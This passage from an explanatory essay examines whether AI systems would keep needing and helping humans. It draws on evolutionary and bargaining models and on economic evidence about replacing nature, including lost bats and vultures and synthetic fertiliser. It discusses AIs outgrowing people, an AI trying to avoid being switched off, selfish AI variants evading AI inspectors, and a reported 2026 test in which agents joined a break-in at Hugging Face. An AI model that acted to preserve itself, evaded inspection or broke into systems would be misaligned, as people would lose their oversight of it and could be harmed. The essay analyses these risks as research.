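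Suppose also that *p* = 0.05. While investment in self-repair yields less than 9, the lineage gives up about 4.5 percent of its growth to help people, and 45 percent of its copies are helpful. Once investment yields more than 9, the lineage still gives up about 4.5 percent, but all of it goes into self-repair, and the helpful share immediately drops to zero. The helpful share could therefore show no decline before it collapsed, so people who wanted a warning would have to watch how productive investment in self-repair was becoming.

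A lineage can also lose the incentive without getting better at self-repair, because people's capacity for repair work is limited. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. In the example with *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, suppose self-repair is initially 2 percent as good as human help, which gives a helpful share of 18 percent. If the number of AIs grows tenfold while human capacity stays the same, each AI can expect a tenth as much help. Self-repair is then 20 percent as good as human help, and the helpful share falls below 1 percent.

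If AIs can keep growing without people, the helpful share eventually stays at zero. If they cannot, shocks keep cutting their numbers, which leaves more human help for each survivor, and helpfulness can return. Dilution would matter more for hardware repairs than for software fixes, because an engineer can replace only so many burnt-out power supplies in a day, while one patch can repair a million copies.

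The third threat is that people may stop targeting their help at AIs that have behaved well. Finding out which AIs these are takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao model two inherited types of human, one that targets its help and one that helps indiscriminately. If the benefits are shared equally, those who target always have fewer descendants because they alone make the effort, and targeting dies out. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and no self-repair, more than 71 percent of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any helpfulness at all.

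Humans evolve far too slowly for this to be a realistic account of how targeting would end. But companies could face the same problem much sooner. A company that paid to investigate an AI's conduct before repairing it would have higher costs than a competitor that repaired everything. Governments could solve this by making every company pay for inspections, as they do with food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model, with its two types of human, leaves out institutions like these.

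### Whether the help would be enough

Even if selection favours some helpfulness, people may need more of it to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow at a steady rate without AI, that helpful AI activity adds to this rate and that self-directed activity subtracts from it. Both effects become stronger as the number of AIs per person rises. Humans then need the helpful share to stay above some minimum. If AI's influence can rise without limit, this minimum is

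harm ÷ (benefit + harm),

where "benefit" is the effect of a given amount of helpful activity on human growth and "harm" is the effect of the same amount of self-directed activity. If AI's influence has a ceiling, the minimum is lower, because natural human growth can make up for some of the harm.

In the earlier example, the helpful share is about 10 percent when self-repair is a tenth as good as human help. That would be enough only if helpful activity did nearly nine times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. If it did less good, and AIs could outgrow the human population without human help, people would eventually die out even with about one AI copy in ten still working for them.

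Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values, all with no self-repair and no rewards. The chance of a shock ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, the cost of helping from 2 to 50 percent and the minimum helpful share from 10 to 90 percent. Selection favoured a helpful share above the minimum in only 2.4 percent of cases. The figure rose to 36 percent with a reward worth a fifth of normal growth, and it was 99.7 percent with much more favourable ranges for the shocks, costs, targeting and minimum share. The 2.4 percent therefore depends heavily on the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading it as the probability that humans will survive.

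In another version of the model, a larger human population can do more repair work, so AIs become more helpful as the human population grows and less helpful as it shrinks. The outcome can then depend on chance. Two simulations of AIs that could partly repair themselves had the same starting point, but in the first human generation, one had five shocks and the other had one. The five shocks held back the AI population long enough for the human population to grow and for helpfulness to pass the minimum. With only one shock, the AIs multiplied faster and the human population declined towards zero. Helpfulness passed the minimum within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 such simulations.

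### AI that cannot repair itself

People fare much better if AIs cannot repair themselves at all. Lo and Zhao prove that such AIs cannot drive the human population to zero, even when selection favours AIs too unhelpful for people to thrive. As the human population shrinks, people can repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AIs. With fewer AIs, people suffer less harm and their population starts growing again. In one simulation, AIs multiplied and people declined, then the AIs collapsed, people recovered and the AIs began to multiply again.

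This resembles the argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, except that here the AIs do not have to understand the danger. The proof assumes that shocks keep coming, that the human capacity for repair is lost if humans disappear, and that the strength of AI's effect on human growth is limited.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the model treats population as a number that can shrink to any fraction, even half a person, and in principle still recover. Real humans could die out after falling to a few scattered survivors.

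Very little self-repair can also be enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose shocks come in 5 percent of generations, and a self-directed lineage grows by half in each of the others. The lineage can grow in the long run without human help if it restores just one copy in about 2,200 after each shock. This is enough because it has, on average, 19 good generations between shocks in which to rebuild from the surviving copies.

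### How much applies to real AI

In a normal generation of this model, AIs multiply even if no people are alive to mine quartz, run power stations or replace worn-out chips. The model leaves out most of the work for which AI needs people today, so it may greatly underestimate how long the incentive to help people would last. If AIs needed human repairs in half of all generations and helping people reduced their growth by a tenth, selection would favour some help for people until self-repair was ten times as good as human repair. But people would still have to direct their help to the AIs that helped them, and a power station usually supplies every data centre on the grid, whatever the AIs inside are doing.

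Selection may also be too slow to matter. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, a population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to the helpful share that selection favoured. At three months per generation, 600 generations would take 150 years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. There might not be a single shock of the kind the model describes in that time, though nobody has good data on how often to expect one.

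People and AIs can change an AI's behaviour much faster than blind selection can. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces the random changes of biological evolution with a directed search, in which AIs design their successors. An AI that foresaw a shock could build a way to repair itself before it happened. Harris also points out that, at least at first, people will decide which AIs get computing power. They will probably restore whichever AI earns them the most money. That would reward AIs for pleasing paying customers, which only partly overlaps with helping humanity.

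The insurance argument also assumes that each copy makes its own choice. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AIs that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule. If every copy puts the task first, the lineage disappears the first time its environment rewards following the rule instead, while a lineage whose copies are split between the two can survive. But copies of one model may well act together. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

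Lo and Zhao show that if all copies in a lineage make the same choice, selection favours either full helpfulness or none. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and perfect targeting, every copy would help if the lineage had no self-repair, but none would help once self-repair was more than about 0.6 percent as good as human help. Coordination would make the protection stronger at first but end it much sooner.

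Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They have no measurements of most of the quantities, and they chose the equation for human growth for its simplicity instead of deriving it from how people get food, land and work, so the numbers could change a great deal. Whatever the exact numbers, an AI's need for people gives it a reason to help them only if helping gets it something it would not otherwise receive.

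### Other models of mutual need

Chakraborty (2026) is more optimistic in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In this model, people and AIs each supply things the other wants, and rules and institutions limit conflict between them. Chakraborty proves that the two sides settle into a stable relationship if the forces that restrain them are stronger than the feedback between them. In simulations, moderate regulation led to lasting cooperation, while too little could let AI dominate and too much held back its development.

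But Chakraborty assumes that AIs will go on needing people for data, maintenance, energy and legitimacy. The model scores how well the kinds of things people supply match the kinds AIs want. Amounts barely affect the score, so an AI that wanted a thousandth as much maintenance, data and energy from people would get nearly the same result. The model can therefore help explain how a partnership stays stable while both sides need it, but not what happens when one side stops needing the other.

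Lo and Zhao's model has no limits on space, so humans and AIs can both multiply forever. *New Approach to Modeling Symbiosis in Biological and Social Systems* (2014) presents a method that could add them, in which each species can change the other's carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. For example, an AI that built data centres on farmland would lower the carrying capacity for humans even if it never harmed anyone directly.

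*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that bargains with people, to find when both sides would be better off than without each other. The most important quantity is the AI's independence, θ, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, because that is all it gains from their cooperation. People are better off than before AI only if this share is more than they need to live as well as they did then. It must also cover what it takes to keep their labour and institutions going.

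That share could be small. If AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, a fifth of those resources would be enough, and trade could leave people better off until θ reached 0.8. In the earlier illustration of Cotra's parity stage, machines alone produce 40 units out of 100, so θ is 0.4. By this measure, the partnership could last well past parity but would end before the AI was fully independent.

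People might get far less than 1 − θ. Mohseni finds that an AI with enough bargaining power would pay them only what it took to keep them working, or what they could get by refusing to cooperate. This could leave them worse off than before AI, even while it depended on them completely. If several groups could supply the same thing, they would undercut one another until none gained from the deal. Ten thousand chip engineers who acted together might bargain well, but ten million interchangeable labourers probably could not. The engineers' gains would protect everyone else only if the engineers shared them.

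An AI's foresight can also help people. Thompson describes an AI that is too strong to punish and has no long-term stake in humanity, but wants goods that people have not yet made. People can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does better by paying them in advance than by robbing them. Mindless selection could respond to such a threat only after the lineages that ignored it had shrunk. In Mohseni's terms, the threat becomes ineffective as θ approaches 1.

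Mohseni agrees that an independent AI might leave people alone if it did not want their land, energy or materials. If it did want those resources, the threat of war would keep protecting people's share only if the damage people could do grew as fast as the AI's output.

Competition between AIs could undermine even a caring AI. Suppose a caring AI leaves 10 percent of its resources to people and a selfish variant keeps everything. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, Mohseni shows that the selfish variant will spread unless it loses at least 10 percent on average to punishment. Inspectors who caught half of the selfish AIs would therefore have to take at least 20 percent of what each caught AI had. If the inspectors were themselves AIs from the same population, they would become less reliable as the selfish variant spread among them.

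An AI can become more capable without needing people less. In Mohseni's model, if capability rises while θ stays the same, the AI's output alone and its output with people grow in the same proportion, so the most it would give people for their help stays at 1 − θ. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still requires people. Nobody has yet measured θ or the ratio of self-repair to human help that Lo and Zhao's result depends on.

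## How substitutable nature has been measured to be

Nobody has measured how well machines could do what people now do for AI. Economists have spent decades on a similar problem, trying to measure how far machines, buildings and skills can make up for the loss of soils, fuels, forests and wildlife.

On the *weak sustainability* view, a country can run down its natural capital without becoming poorer, as long as it builds enough made capital, such as factories, roads and schools. On the *strong sustainability* view, some natural capital does things that nothing else can do, so a country has to keep it however rich it becomes. Suppose a country fells a forest worth $1 billion and uses the money to build a port worth $1 billion. It has lost nothing on the weak view, but on the strong view it may have lost something the port can't replace, for example if the forest was holding the soil on the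 hillsides.

*Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many measures of national wealth follow the weak view, and some treat natural and made capital as perfect substitutes. How substitutable they are also affects how long economies can grow. *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) explains that if made capital is a poor substitute for natural capital, growth cannot continue as exhaustible resources run out, unless technology keeps improving.

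People who think an AI would always need humanity take the strong view of human work. They expect that the AI would still lack something only people supply, however many robots it built.

### What an elasticity measures

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. If nature becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines, producers will use more machines for each unit of nature. The elasticity is 2 if the ratio of machines to nature rises by 2 percent, and 0.5 if it rises by half a percent.

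Economists usually put the elasticity, *σ*, into this production function:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*) × *N*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *Y* is output, *K* is made capital, *N* is natural capital and *a* is the weight on made capital. Suppose the weights are equal and we start with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1. If the elasticity is 2, the formula becomes

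*Y* = (½√*K* + ½√*N*)².

With no nature at all, output is *K*/4, so four units of capital restore it to 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes

*Y* = 2*KN*/(*K* + *N*).

Output is then always less than 2*N*, so once nature falls to half a unit or below, no amount of capital can restore the original output. The table shows how much capital would keep output at 1 in both cases and at an elasticity of 1, where output is the square root of *K* × *N*.

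| Nature left | Capital needed, elasticity 2 | Capital needed, elasticity 1 | Capital needed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 2.84 | 10 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 4 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The three columns are close together when about a fifth of nature or less is lost. An economist who had seen only small losses could easily mistake one case for another, even though the cases lead to opposite conclusions about losing all of nature. This is a serious problem for the estimates because most of the data come from small changes.

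Nature can also be worth keeping when the elasticity is high. At an elasticity of 2, four units of capital produce 1 unit of output on their own and 2.25 units when combined with one unit of nature. Someone who owned both would keep the nature unless its upkeep used more than the 1.25 units of output it adds. People would be in a similar position at Cotra's adequacy and parity stages.

### Estimates from factories and farms

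Much of the research began after the 1973 oil crisis, when economists asked whether factories could use more equipment and less fuel. The early estimates conflicted. Cohen and colleagues list one study of manufacturing that put the elasticity between equipment and energy at just over 1, and another that put it below −3. A negative elasticity means that when fuel becomes more expensive, factories buy less equipment as well.

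The trouble arose partly because these studies used a kind of elasticity that becomes erratic when an input accounts for a tiny share of costs, and energy is less than 3 percent of costs in most industries. Later economists preferred to measure how the ratio of equipment to energy changes when energy becomes more expensive. On this measure, the estimates from the same two studies are 0.33 to 0.92 and 0.27 to 0.34, and equipment and energy were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases. But "substitutes" here means only that the elasticity is above zero, and at 0.3 equipment would still be a very poor replacement for energy.

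Cohen and colleagues distrust most of these numbers. A factory with many orders buys more fuel and more machines, which can make it look as if the two have to be used together. Machines may also become more efficient while fuel is becoming more expensive, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fuel saving is due to the price. Many studies also use averages for whole industries or countries, or assume a formula that largely determines the result.

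*How Substitutable Is Natural Capital?* (Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato, 2007) reports one of the more hopeful results. It compared 67 countries and found elasticities of around one or greater for land, which would make land fairly easy to replace. But a country that produces a lot on little land may have better soil, more trade or a different mix of industries, so its example does not prove that another country could give up land and build machines instead.

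Cohen and colleagues found only two studies that they consider reasonably reliable. One covers Canadian cement and metal producers from 1961 to 2003. Allowing for statistical error, its estimated elasticity of substitution between equipment and energy is 0.16 to 0.53 for cement and 0.13 to 0.69 for metals. The other finds that clean energy replaces dirty energy well, but this only replaces one kind of energy with another.

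Because there are so few good estimates, Cohen and colleagues also looked at what engineers and farmers have achieved. Industry has cut its energy use per unit of output by only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, and demand has grown faster than that, so industry used 79 percent more energy in 2014 than in 1973. Farmers may have to produce nearly twice as much food by 2050, but in the United States and western Europe they already irrigate and fertilise much of their land heavily, so further increases in yield could be expensive. Cohen and colleagues conclude that substitutability is low to moderate in both cases. This evidence is indirect because it shows how much energy and land people saved at the prices they faced, and they might have saved much more if they had been desperate.

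The measured elasticity also depends on the scale of the study. A coal-fired power station cannot burn anything else without huge investment, so the elasticity for the plant is very low. But an electricity company can close the plant and build wind farms, so the elasticity for the whole industry is much higher. Similarly, an AI would find substitution easier if it could redesign the whole supply chain than if it had to keep existing factories running.

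The review also includes estimates of how easily equipment replaces human labour, which is closer to an AI's situation. A study of American firms found values of 0.37 to 0.70, and one using national data found 1.03 to 1.43. These results fall on both sides of 1, the point where the prospects for replacing a scarce input change completely. They also come from workplaces that still had workers, so they show how employers adjust the number of people per machine, but not whether a factory could run with no people.

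### What people would accept in exchange

Other economists measure how willing people are to give up nature for goods they can buy. The formula is the same, except that *Y* is a person's satisfaction instead of a factory's output.

Few ecosystem services have a price, so Drupp and colleagues used surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a service such as a cleaner river. They collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies around the world. When income was 1 percent higher, people were willing to pay about 0.6 percent more, with a likely range of 0.5 to 0.7. With the production function above, the elasticity of substitution is 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7, which would make goods a fairly close substitute for nature.

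The income figure varied by service. It was about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, and about 0.9 for spiritual and religious values, which gives 1.1. So people seem more willing to accept a replacement for a service they merely use than for a place they value for itself. If so, nature is protected partly because people value it for itself, and an indifferent AI would not value people that way.

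Drupp and colleagues also calculate that as nature becomes scarcer, the value of ecosystem services relative to goods rises by about 1.7 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 41 years. They get this rate by multiplying 0.6 by the difference between the growth rates of goods and ecosystem services. If robots multiplied while the number of people stayed the same, each person's work might likewise become more valuable to an AI. But the increase would be smaller if robots were better at replacing people, and zero if they were perfect substitutes.

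A more direct experiment found people much less willing to trade nature for goods. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (2024) estimates a separate elasticity for each of almost 1,500 people from their choices between market goods and forest services. The median was about 0.4, though people differed greatly. If forests and goods had equal weight, no amount of goods could fully compensate a person with this elasticity for losing more than 37 percent of the forest.

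These numbers need not contradict each other, because Drupp and colleagues combined many services and inferred the elasticity from average incomes, while the experiment looked only at individuals' choices about forests. Both depend on what people said or chose in a study, which may not match what they would do if the forest were about to disappear.

A single elasticity can also leave out a minimum requirement, such as the water and food people need however many other goods they own. When economists add this to the formula, an elasticity that begins near 2 falls below 1 as nature shrinks towards the minimum. An AI's need for people could follow the same pattern, so it might easily manage without most of its technicians but not without the last few thousand.

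Studies of preferences, though, are mostly poor evidence about an indifferent AI. A hiker who wants a real forest will not accept a picture of one, but the AI would be like a paper mill, which will accept wood from anywhere. The estimates from production are therefore the relevant ones, but Cohen and colleagues found little in them to trust.

### American farmers without bats

Sudden wildlife losses avoid one problem with these estimates, because they show what happens when a large part of a service disappears. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease that kills bats, appeared in New York in 2006 and gradually spread across the United States. Many bats eat insects that damage crops, so farmers in one county after another lost free pest control.

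In *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, Frank (2024) compared changes in counties that the disease had reached with changes in counties it had not. He found that farmers in the affected counties increased their insecticide use by 31.1 percent and that infant mortality there rose by 7.9 percent. Mongabay (2024) reports that the rise in infant mortality amounted to 1,334 deaths in 245 counties between 2006 and 2017, and that Frank checked whether weather, crop changes or unemployment could explain the result.

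Insecticide was more harmful than the bats it replaced, and it also worked less well. After the loss of the bats, farmers planted as much land as before, but the quality of their crops probably fell, and Frank estimates that their crop revenue dropped by nearly 29 percent.

Farmers bore only part of the cost. ScienceAlert reports Frank's estimate that they lost $26.9 billion over the period. Frank values the infant deaths at another $12.4 billion, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the value of preventing a death. A farmer deciding whether to spray would consider the price of the insecticide and the crops it saved, but would have no financial reason to consider the harm to a neighbour's baby.

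The link to infant deaths is controversial. Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, object that Frank linked the bat disease to insecticide use and separately to infant deaths, but never tested whether deaths rose most where farmers sprayed most. Four to five years after the disease arrived, insecticide use was still rising while the effect on infant deaths was shrinking. The results for most individual years were not statistically significant, and became so only when Frank combined years. He also had to estimate when the disease arrived, because confirmation typically came two years after the first suspicion. He used county averages, which don't show how much insecticide any particular mother or baby was exposed to.

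Frank replied that any other cause of the deaths would have had to follow the disease from county to county and year to year. He also said that farmers use many different insecticides, whose combined effects are too complicated to measure directly with his data. His critics respond in *Critical discussion of recently published claims of a causal relationship* (2025) that this difficulty is a reason to make a weaker claim, and that researchers could test blood and tissue for insecticides.

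Frank's first point is a good reason to think that losing bats did some harm. The need to combine years does not seriously weaken his result, since one year of data may be too little. But the critics are right that his design gives much stronger evidence that deaths rose after the bats died than that insecticide caused those deaths. The estimates of insecticide use are also imprecise for single years, although it makes sense that farmers would spray more when there were more insects.

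The most important result for a supplier's fate is that farmers used the substitute even though it was worse. An AI might do the same if its own losses were small enough. For example, a replacement for human-run industry could poison the air and still be acceptable to an AI, because the AI would not need to breathe.

### India without vultures

India lost a natural service and mostly failed to replace it. The country may once have had more than 50 million vultures. Farmers left dead cattle in the open, where a group of vultures could strip a cow to its bones within 40 minutes. In the early 1990s a patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired, cheap versions appeared, and farmers began giving the drug to their cattle in 1994. Vultures that ate a treated animal died of kidney failure within weeks. Their numbers fell by more than 95 percent in a few years, and scientists did not discover why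 until 2004.

Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, studied how the vultures' collapse affected human health. Nobody had counted the vultures in each district before they died, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of where the three affected species lived. They compared death rates from 1988 to 2005 in districts that had been well suited to vultures with those in districts that had not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends before 1994, but afterwards they rose in the vulture districts relative to the others.

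The size of the increase depends heavily on which other factors the comparison adjusts for. The ranges below are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, 2000–2005 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 153 districts, allowing for changes in each large region | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
| 153 districts, also allowing for a separate trend in each state | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
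| 150 districts, allowing for any yearly change in each state | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| 324 districts, allowing for a separate trend in each state | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |

Frank and Sudarshan prefer the second estimate, a 4.7 percent rise in the death rate. They calculate that this means about 104,000 extra deaths a year, valued at $69.4 billion. The estimate in the last row uses incomplete records from many more districts and is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, although the increase in towns was still clear in that sample.

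Other evidence suggests how the deaths might have happened. Dogs and rats also eat carcasses, but they leave rotting flesh behind and spread disease. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. In towns, faecal bacteria in water more than doubled in the affected districts compared with the others. Death rates also seemed to rise more where there was more livestock, though this difference became small and uncertain under the strictest comparison.

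Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues, in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?*, reanalysed the same data and found no significant link between vultures and the change in death rates. Some of them work in vulture conservation, and they agree that losing the birds may have harmed people's health, but they think the data are too poor to show how much. Many deaths in India went unrecorded, and registration was improving at different speeds in different places. The maps may also not separate the districts well, because at least one of the three species had lived throughout 82 percent of them, leaving few places without vultures for comparison. When Dalvi and colleagues compared districts within each state, the vulture districts had the larger increase in only 6 of 11 states for 2005 and 4 of 10 for 2003.

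Part of the reanalysis is also questionable. Dalvi and colleagues found that recorded deaths rose most in districts where they had been lowest, attributed this increase to better registration and subtracted it. But the same pattern would appear if some districts had unusually low figures in the first year and then returned to normal, so the correction may remove real changes. Even so, the original result shrinks by two thirds when the controls change and disappears in a different analysis, which makes it weak support for a figure as exact as 104,000.

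Despite these doubts, there is still a case for building a substitute. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that a national network of incinerators for dead cattle would cost about $768 million a year. At the value they give to a life, the network would justify its cost if it prevented about 1,200 deaths a year, around 1 percent of the deaths they estimate. Yet in 2020 a government report found incinerators or similar plants in very few cities, and one modern machine in Delhi had stood unused for years because nobody brought carcasses to it.

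Frank and Sudarshan explain this by pointing out that a farmer who buries a cow deeply has to pay for the labour himself, but if he dumps it in a river, other people get ill. Vultures also came to the carcass, whereas someone has to take it to an incinerator. A single AI in control of everything would bear all of its own losses, so it would be more likely to build the substitute.

People's need for vultures did little to protect the birds, even after people understood it. The Indian government banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but surveys up to 2018 found that farmers still used it widely. A safer drug costs about the same but takes around four hours to work instead of 15 minutes. Vultures lay only one or two eggs a year, and their numbers have not recovered. No one had decided that vultures were no longer worth keeping, and an AI might also destroy people it needed by accident if it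 did not know what they depended on. A very capable AI would probably make fewer such mistakes.

### When the technology changes

All these measurements depend on the technology available at the time. Farmers who lost their bats had to choose from the insecticides on sale, and Canadian cement makers from existing kiln designs. But an AI deciding whether it still needs people may have machines that do not exist today.

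A new machine can make an old elasticity useless. In the earlier case with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of capital could make up for losing half of nature. Suppose engineers then invent a machine that does nature's job half as well, so that two of them replace one unit of nature. Even with no nature left, three units of capital would bring output back to 1, with one unit in its old role and two as the new machines. An economist with perfect data from before the invention would have measured 0.5 correctly and had no warning of this change.

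An estimate from 1920 would have shown that tractors could not replace horses for weeding between rows of crops, which was true until the Farmall went on sale in 1924. Bats lost much of their value to cotton growers in the south-western United States between 1990 and 2008, partly because growers began planting cotton that makes its own insecticide.

New technology can also make a supplier more valuable, as railways did for horses in the nineteenth century. But inventors respond to shortages and high prices, and an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have a further reason to look for replacements. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is low today, an AI that removed people now would lose a great deal, but this is weak evidence about what it would lose after spending ten years building substitutes.

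Measuring the same elasticity every few years would show how quickly substitutes were improving. Economists cannot yet do this for nature, because there are only two reasonably reliable studies of natural capital in production, and they cover different things.

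## Ecosystem services that were replaced

Economists have few reliable estimates of how easily people can replace nature, but people have been replacing parts of it for centuries. Goods have been the easiest to replace. Coal and oil replaced firewood, synthetic fibres replaced much of the wool and cotton, and factories now make many drugs that once came only from plants. Services such as water purification and flood control are harder to replace, though treatment plants and levees often do these jobs. The processes that keep an ecosystem running, such as soil formation, are the hardest. Chemical fertiliser is the major exception, having largely taken over the supply of nutrients to crops. Many other processes have no substitute, or only an extremely expensive one.

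Technology often enhances a natural service instead of replacing it. A fruit grower who puts up nest boxes gets more birds but still relies on them to eat caterpillars. Enhancement usually does less harm than replacement, and it gives the grower a reason to look after the birds. People have rarely worked out the full cost of replacements, and some seem to cost more than the natural service did.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Synthetic Abundance* is more hopeful. It describes a progression from harvesting wild things to farming them, and then to making substitutes in factories. People hunted whales for lamp oil until kerosene replaced it. Fish farms now supply more than half of the fish people eat. Synthetic rubber and fibres need very little land.

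Replacing whale oil could help whales, because people had been killing them to get it. But whalers with better ships killed tens of thousands a year in the twentieth century, and substitutes made whaling unprofitable only later. Replacement could instead harm a supplier that people feed and shelter because it is useful, such as a working horse. People who worked for an AI would be more like the horse, unless the work was killing them.

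### Nitrogen for the soil

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it until something combines it with another element. For most of history, bacteria did nearly all of this, many of them in the roots of legumes such as clover and beans. Farmers planted legumes between other crops and spread manure, which returned some of the nitrogen that harvests removed. In the nineteenth century they also bought guano, the dried droppings of sea birds, from islands off Peru, and nitrate from the Chilean desert. Miners could dig up both much faster than they formed.

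The renewable sources all needed land. A field of clover cannot grow wheat in the same year, and the cows that produce manure need pasture. According to Eurozine's *The alchemists of Ludwigshafen*, economists such as Malthus and Ricardo saw food production as the most dismal limit on industrial growth. They could imagine machines taking over physical work, but more people would still need more food.

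In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a way round this limit. At high pressure and temperature, and with the help of a catalyst, nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and the company opened the first plant in 1913. Most farmers began using synthetic nitrogen only after the Second World War, so the change took about forty years. The Haber-Bosch process uses a lot of energy, but it needs hardly any land, and farmers can apply the fertiliser when and where a crop needs it.

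Roughly half of humanity now eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen, which makes it very hard to go back to farming without it. McGuire, in *Biodiversity, Healthy Soils, and their Combination in Regenerative Agriculture*, argues that healthy soils and biodiversity can reduce the need for fertiliser but not replace it. In 1913, when the world had fewer than two billion people, a failure of the new nitrogen factories would hardly have mattered. Today, manure and clover could not make up for such a failure, even though they work as well as they ever did. In Lo and Zhao's model, human repair crews would lose importance in the same way as the number of AIs grew and the number of crews did not.

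Synthetic nitrogen also does damage that farmers did not pay for and that scientists took decades to understand. Some of it washes into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae rot, they use up the oxygen fish need. Some escapes into the air as nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

Whether farmers kept the old suppliers depended on their other uses. Farmers still keep cattle for milk and meat and grow soybeans to sell, but they have less reason to plant clover just to feed the soil. The land did not necessarily return to nature. Breakthrough Institute credits fertiliser, new seeds, pesticides and irrigation with tripling cereal yields in 50 years on about the same area of land. It estimates that these technologies have halved the expansion of farmland since the 1960s, sparing an area the size of Western Europe. But it also accepts that growth in population and consumption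 has so far outweighed such savings. An AI with very efficient machines might likewise keep using more land.

### Birds that ate insects

Around 1900, American conservationists argued for protecting birds because they ate the insects that ate crops. The study of how much this pest control was worth was called economic ornithology, and the US Department of Agriculture set up a section for it in 1885, according to Conversable Economist's *Economics Is for the Birds* (2024). Hundreds of scientists in many countries produced more than 1,000 publications on the subject, most of them between 1880 and 1920.

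In *Betting against Human Ingenuity*, Kronenberg (2015) describes the work of Frank Chapman, a banker who left his career to work on birds. In 1903 Chapman wrote a report on the value of birds to the state, crediting them with eating insects, weed seeds and field mice and with clearing up carrion. He also mentioned birdsong and the pleasure of watching birds, and admitted that birds ate fruit. But his colleagues concentrated on pest control, because farming mattered politically and the benefit was fairly easy to express in money. Such arguments were needed at the time because hunters were killing birds for hat feathers and some laws provided bounties for shooting them.

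The ornithologists cut open birds' stomachs, counted what they had eaten and estimated how much damage each species had prevented or caused. The government published the results for farmers. *Some Common Birds Useful to the Farmer* (Beal, 1915) covers more than 50 species and describes birds as one of the greatest factors in limiting insect pests. Others thought that without birds, pests would make farming almost impossible.

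Counting the insects in birds' stomachs doesn't show how much the birds protect crops. If a bird eats 100 caterpillars, but disease, cold or other predators would have killed 80 of them anyway, it has spared the crop only 20. If it has also eaten insects that prey on caterpillars, it may have spared the crop fewer still. Critics at the time also doubted that birds would ever eliminate a pest, since that would destroy their own food supply.

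Industrial pesticides spread in the 1930s, and economic ornithology was obsolete by the 1940s. The replacement took little more than a decade, much less time than synthetic nitrogen had needed. Kronenberg writes that pesticides were cheaper than birds and far more effective. They were also easier to control, because a farmer with twice as many insects can buy twice as much spray but cannot order twice as many birds. Marginal Revolution's *Economic ornithology* (2024) quotes a history of the field, according to which its scientists could never prove that their methods increased the number of helpful birds. Kronenberg agrees that the field had other problems but considers pesticides the ultimate cause of its collapse.

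People discovered some of the harm only later. The pesticides killed many birds that came to sprayed fields to eat the insects. So the substitute that ended farmers' need for birds also directly harmed the birds.

Yet Americans went on liking and protecting birds after they had stopped needing them. Conservationists had meanwhile developed other arguments, and Chapman wrote popular bird guides and started a Christmas bird count that turned birdwatching into a shared hobby.

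Birds may also have kept contributing to harvests more than the history suggests, even if pesticides ended farmers' reason to value them. *Great Tits (Parus major) Reduce Caterpillar Damage in Commercial Apple Orchards* reports that insects' resistance to pesticides, public hostility to spraying and tighter laws have revived interest in using predators to control pests. Researchers had mostly overlooked birds, presuming that bird numbers could not rise fast enough during an outbreak. But most studies of birds as pest controllers find that they reduce the number of harmful insects.

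### Pollination

Farmers have several ways to manage without wild pollinators, but none of them works everywhere. The most widespread is to keep or rent honeybees, as California's almond growers do, which replaces wild insects with managed ones. Apple growers in the Hengduan mountains of south-western China have pollinated by hand where natural pollination failed, but this takes so much labour that it makes sense only where wages are low or the fruit is valuable.

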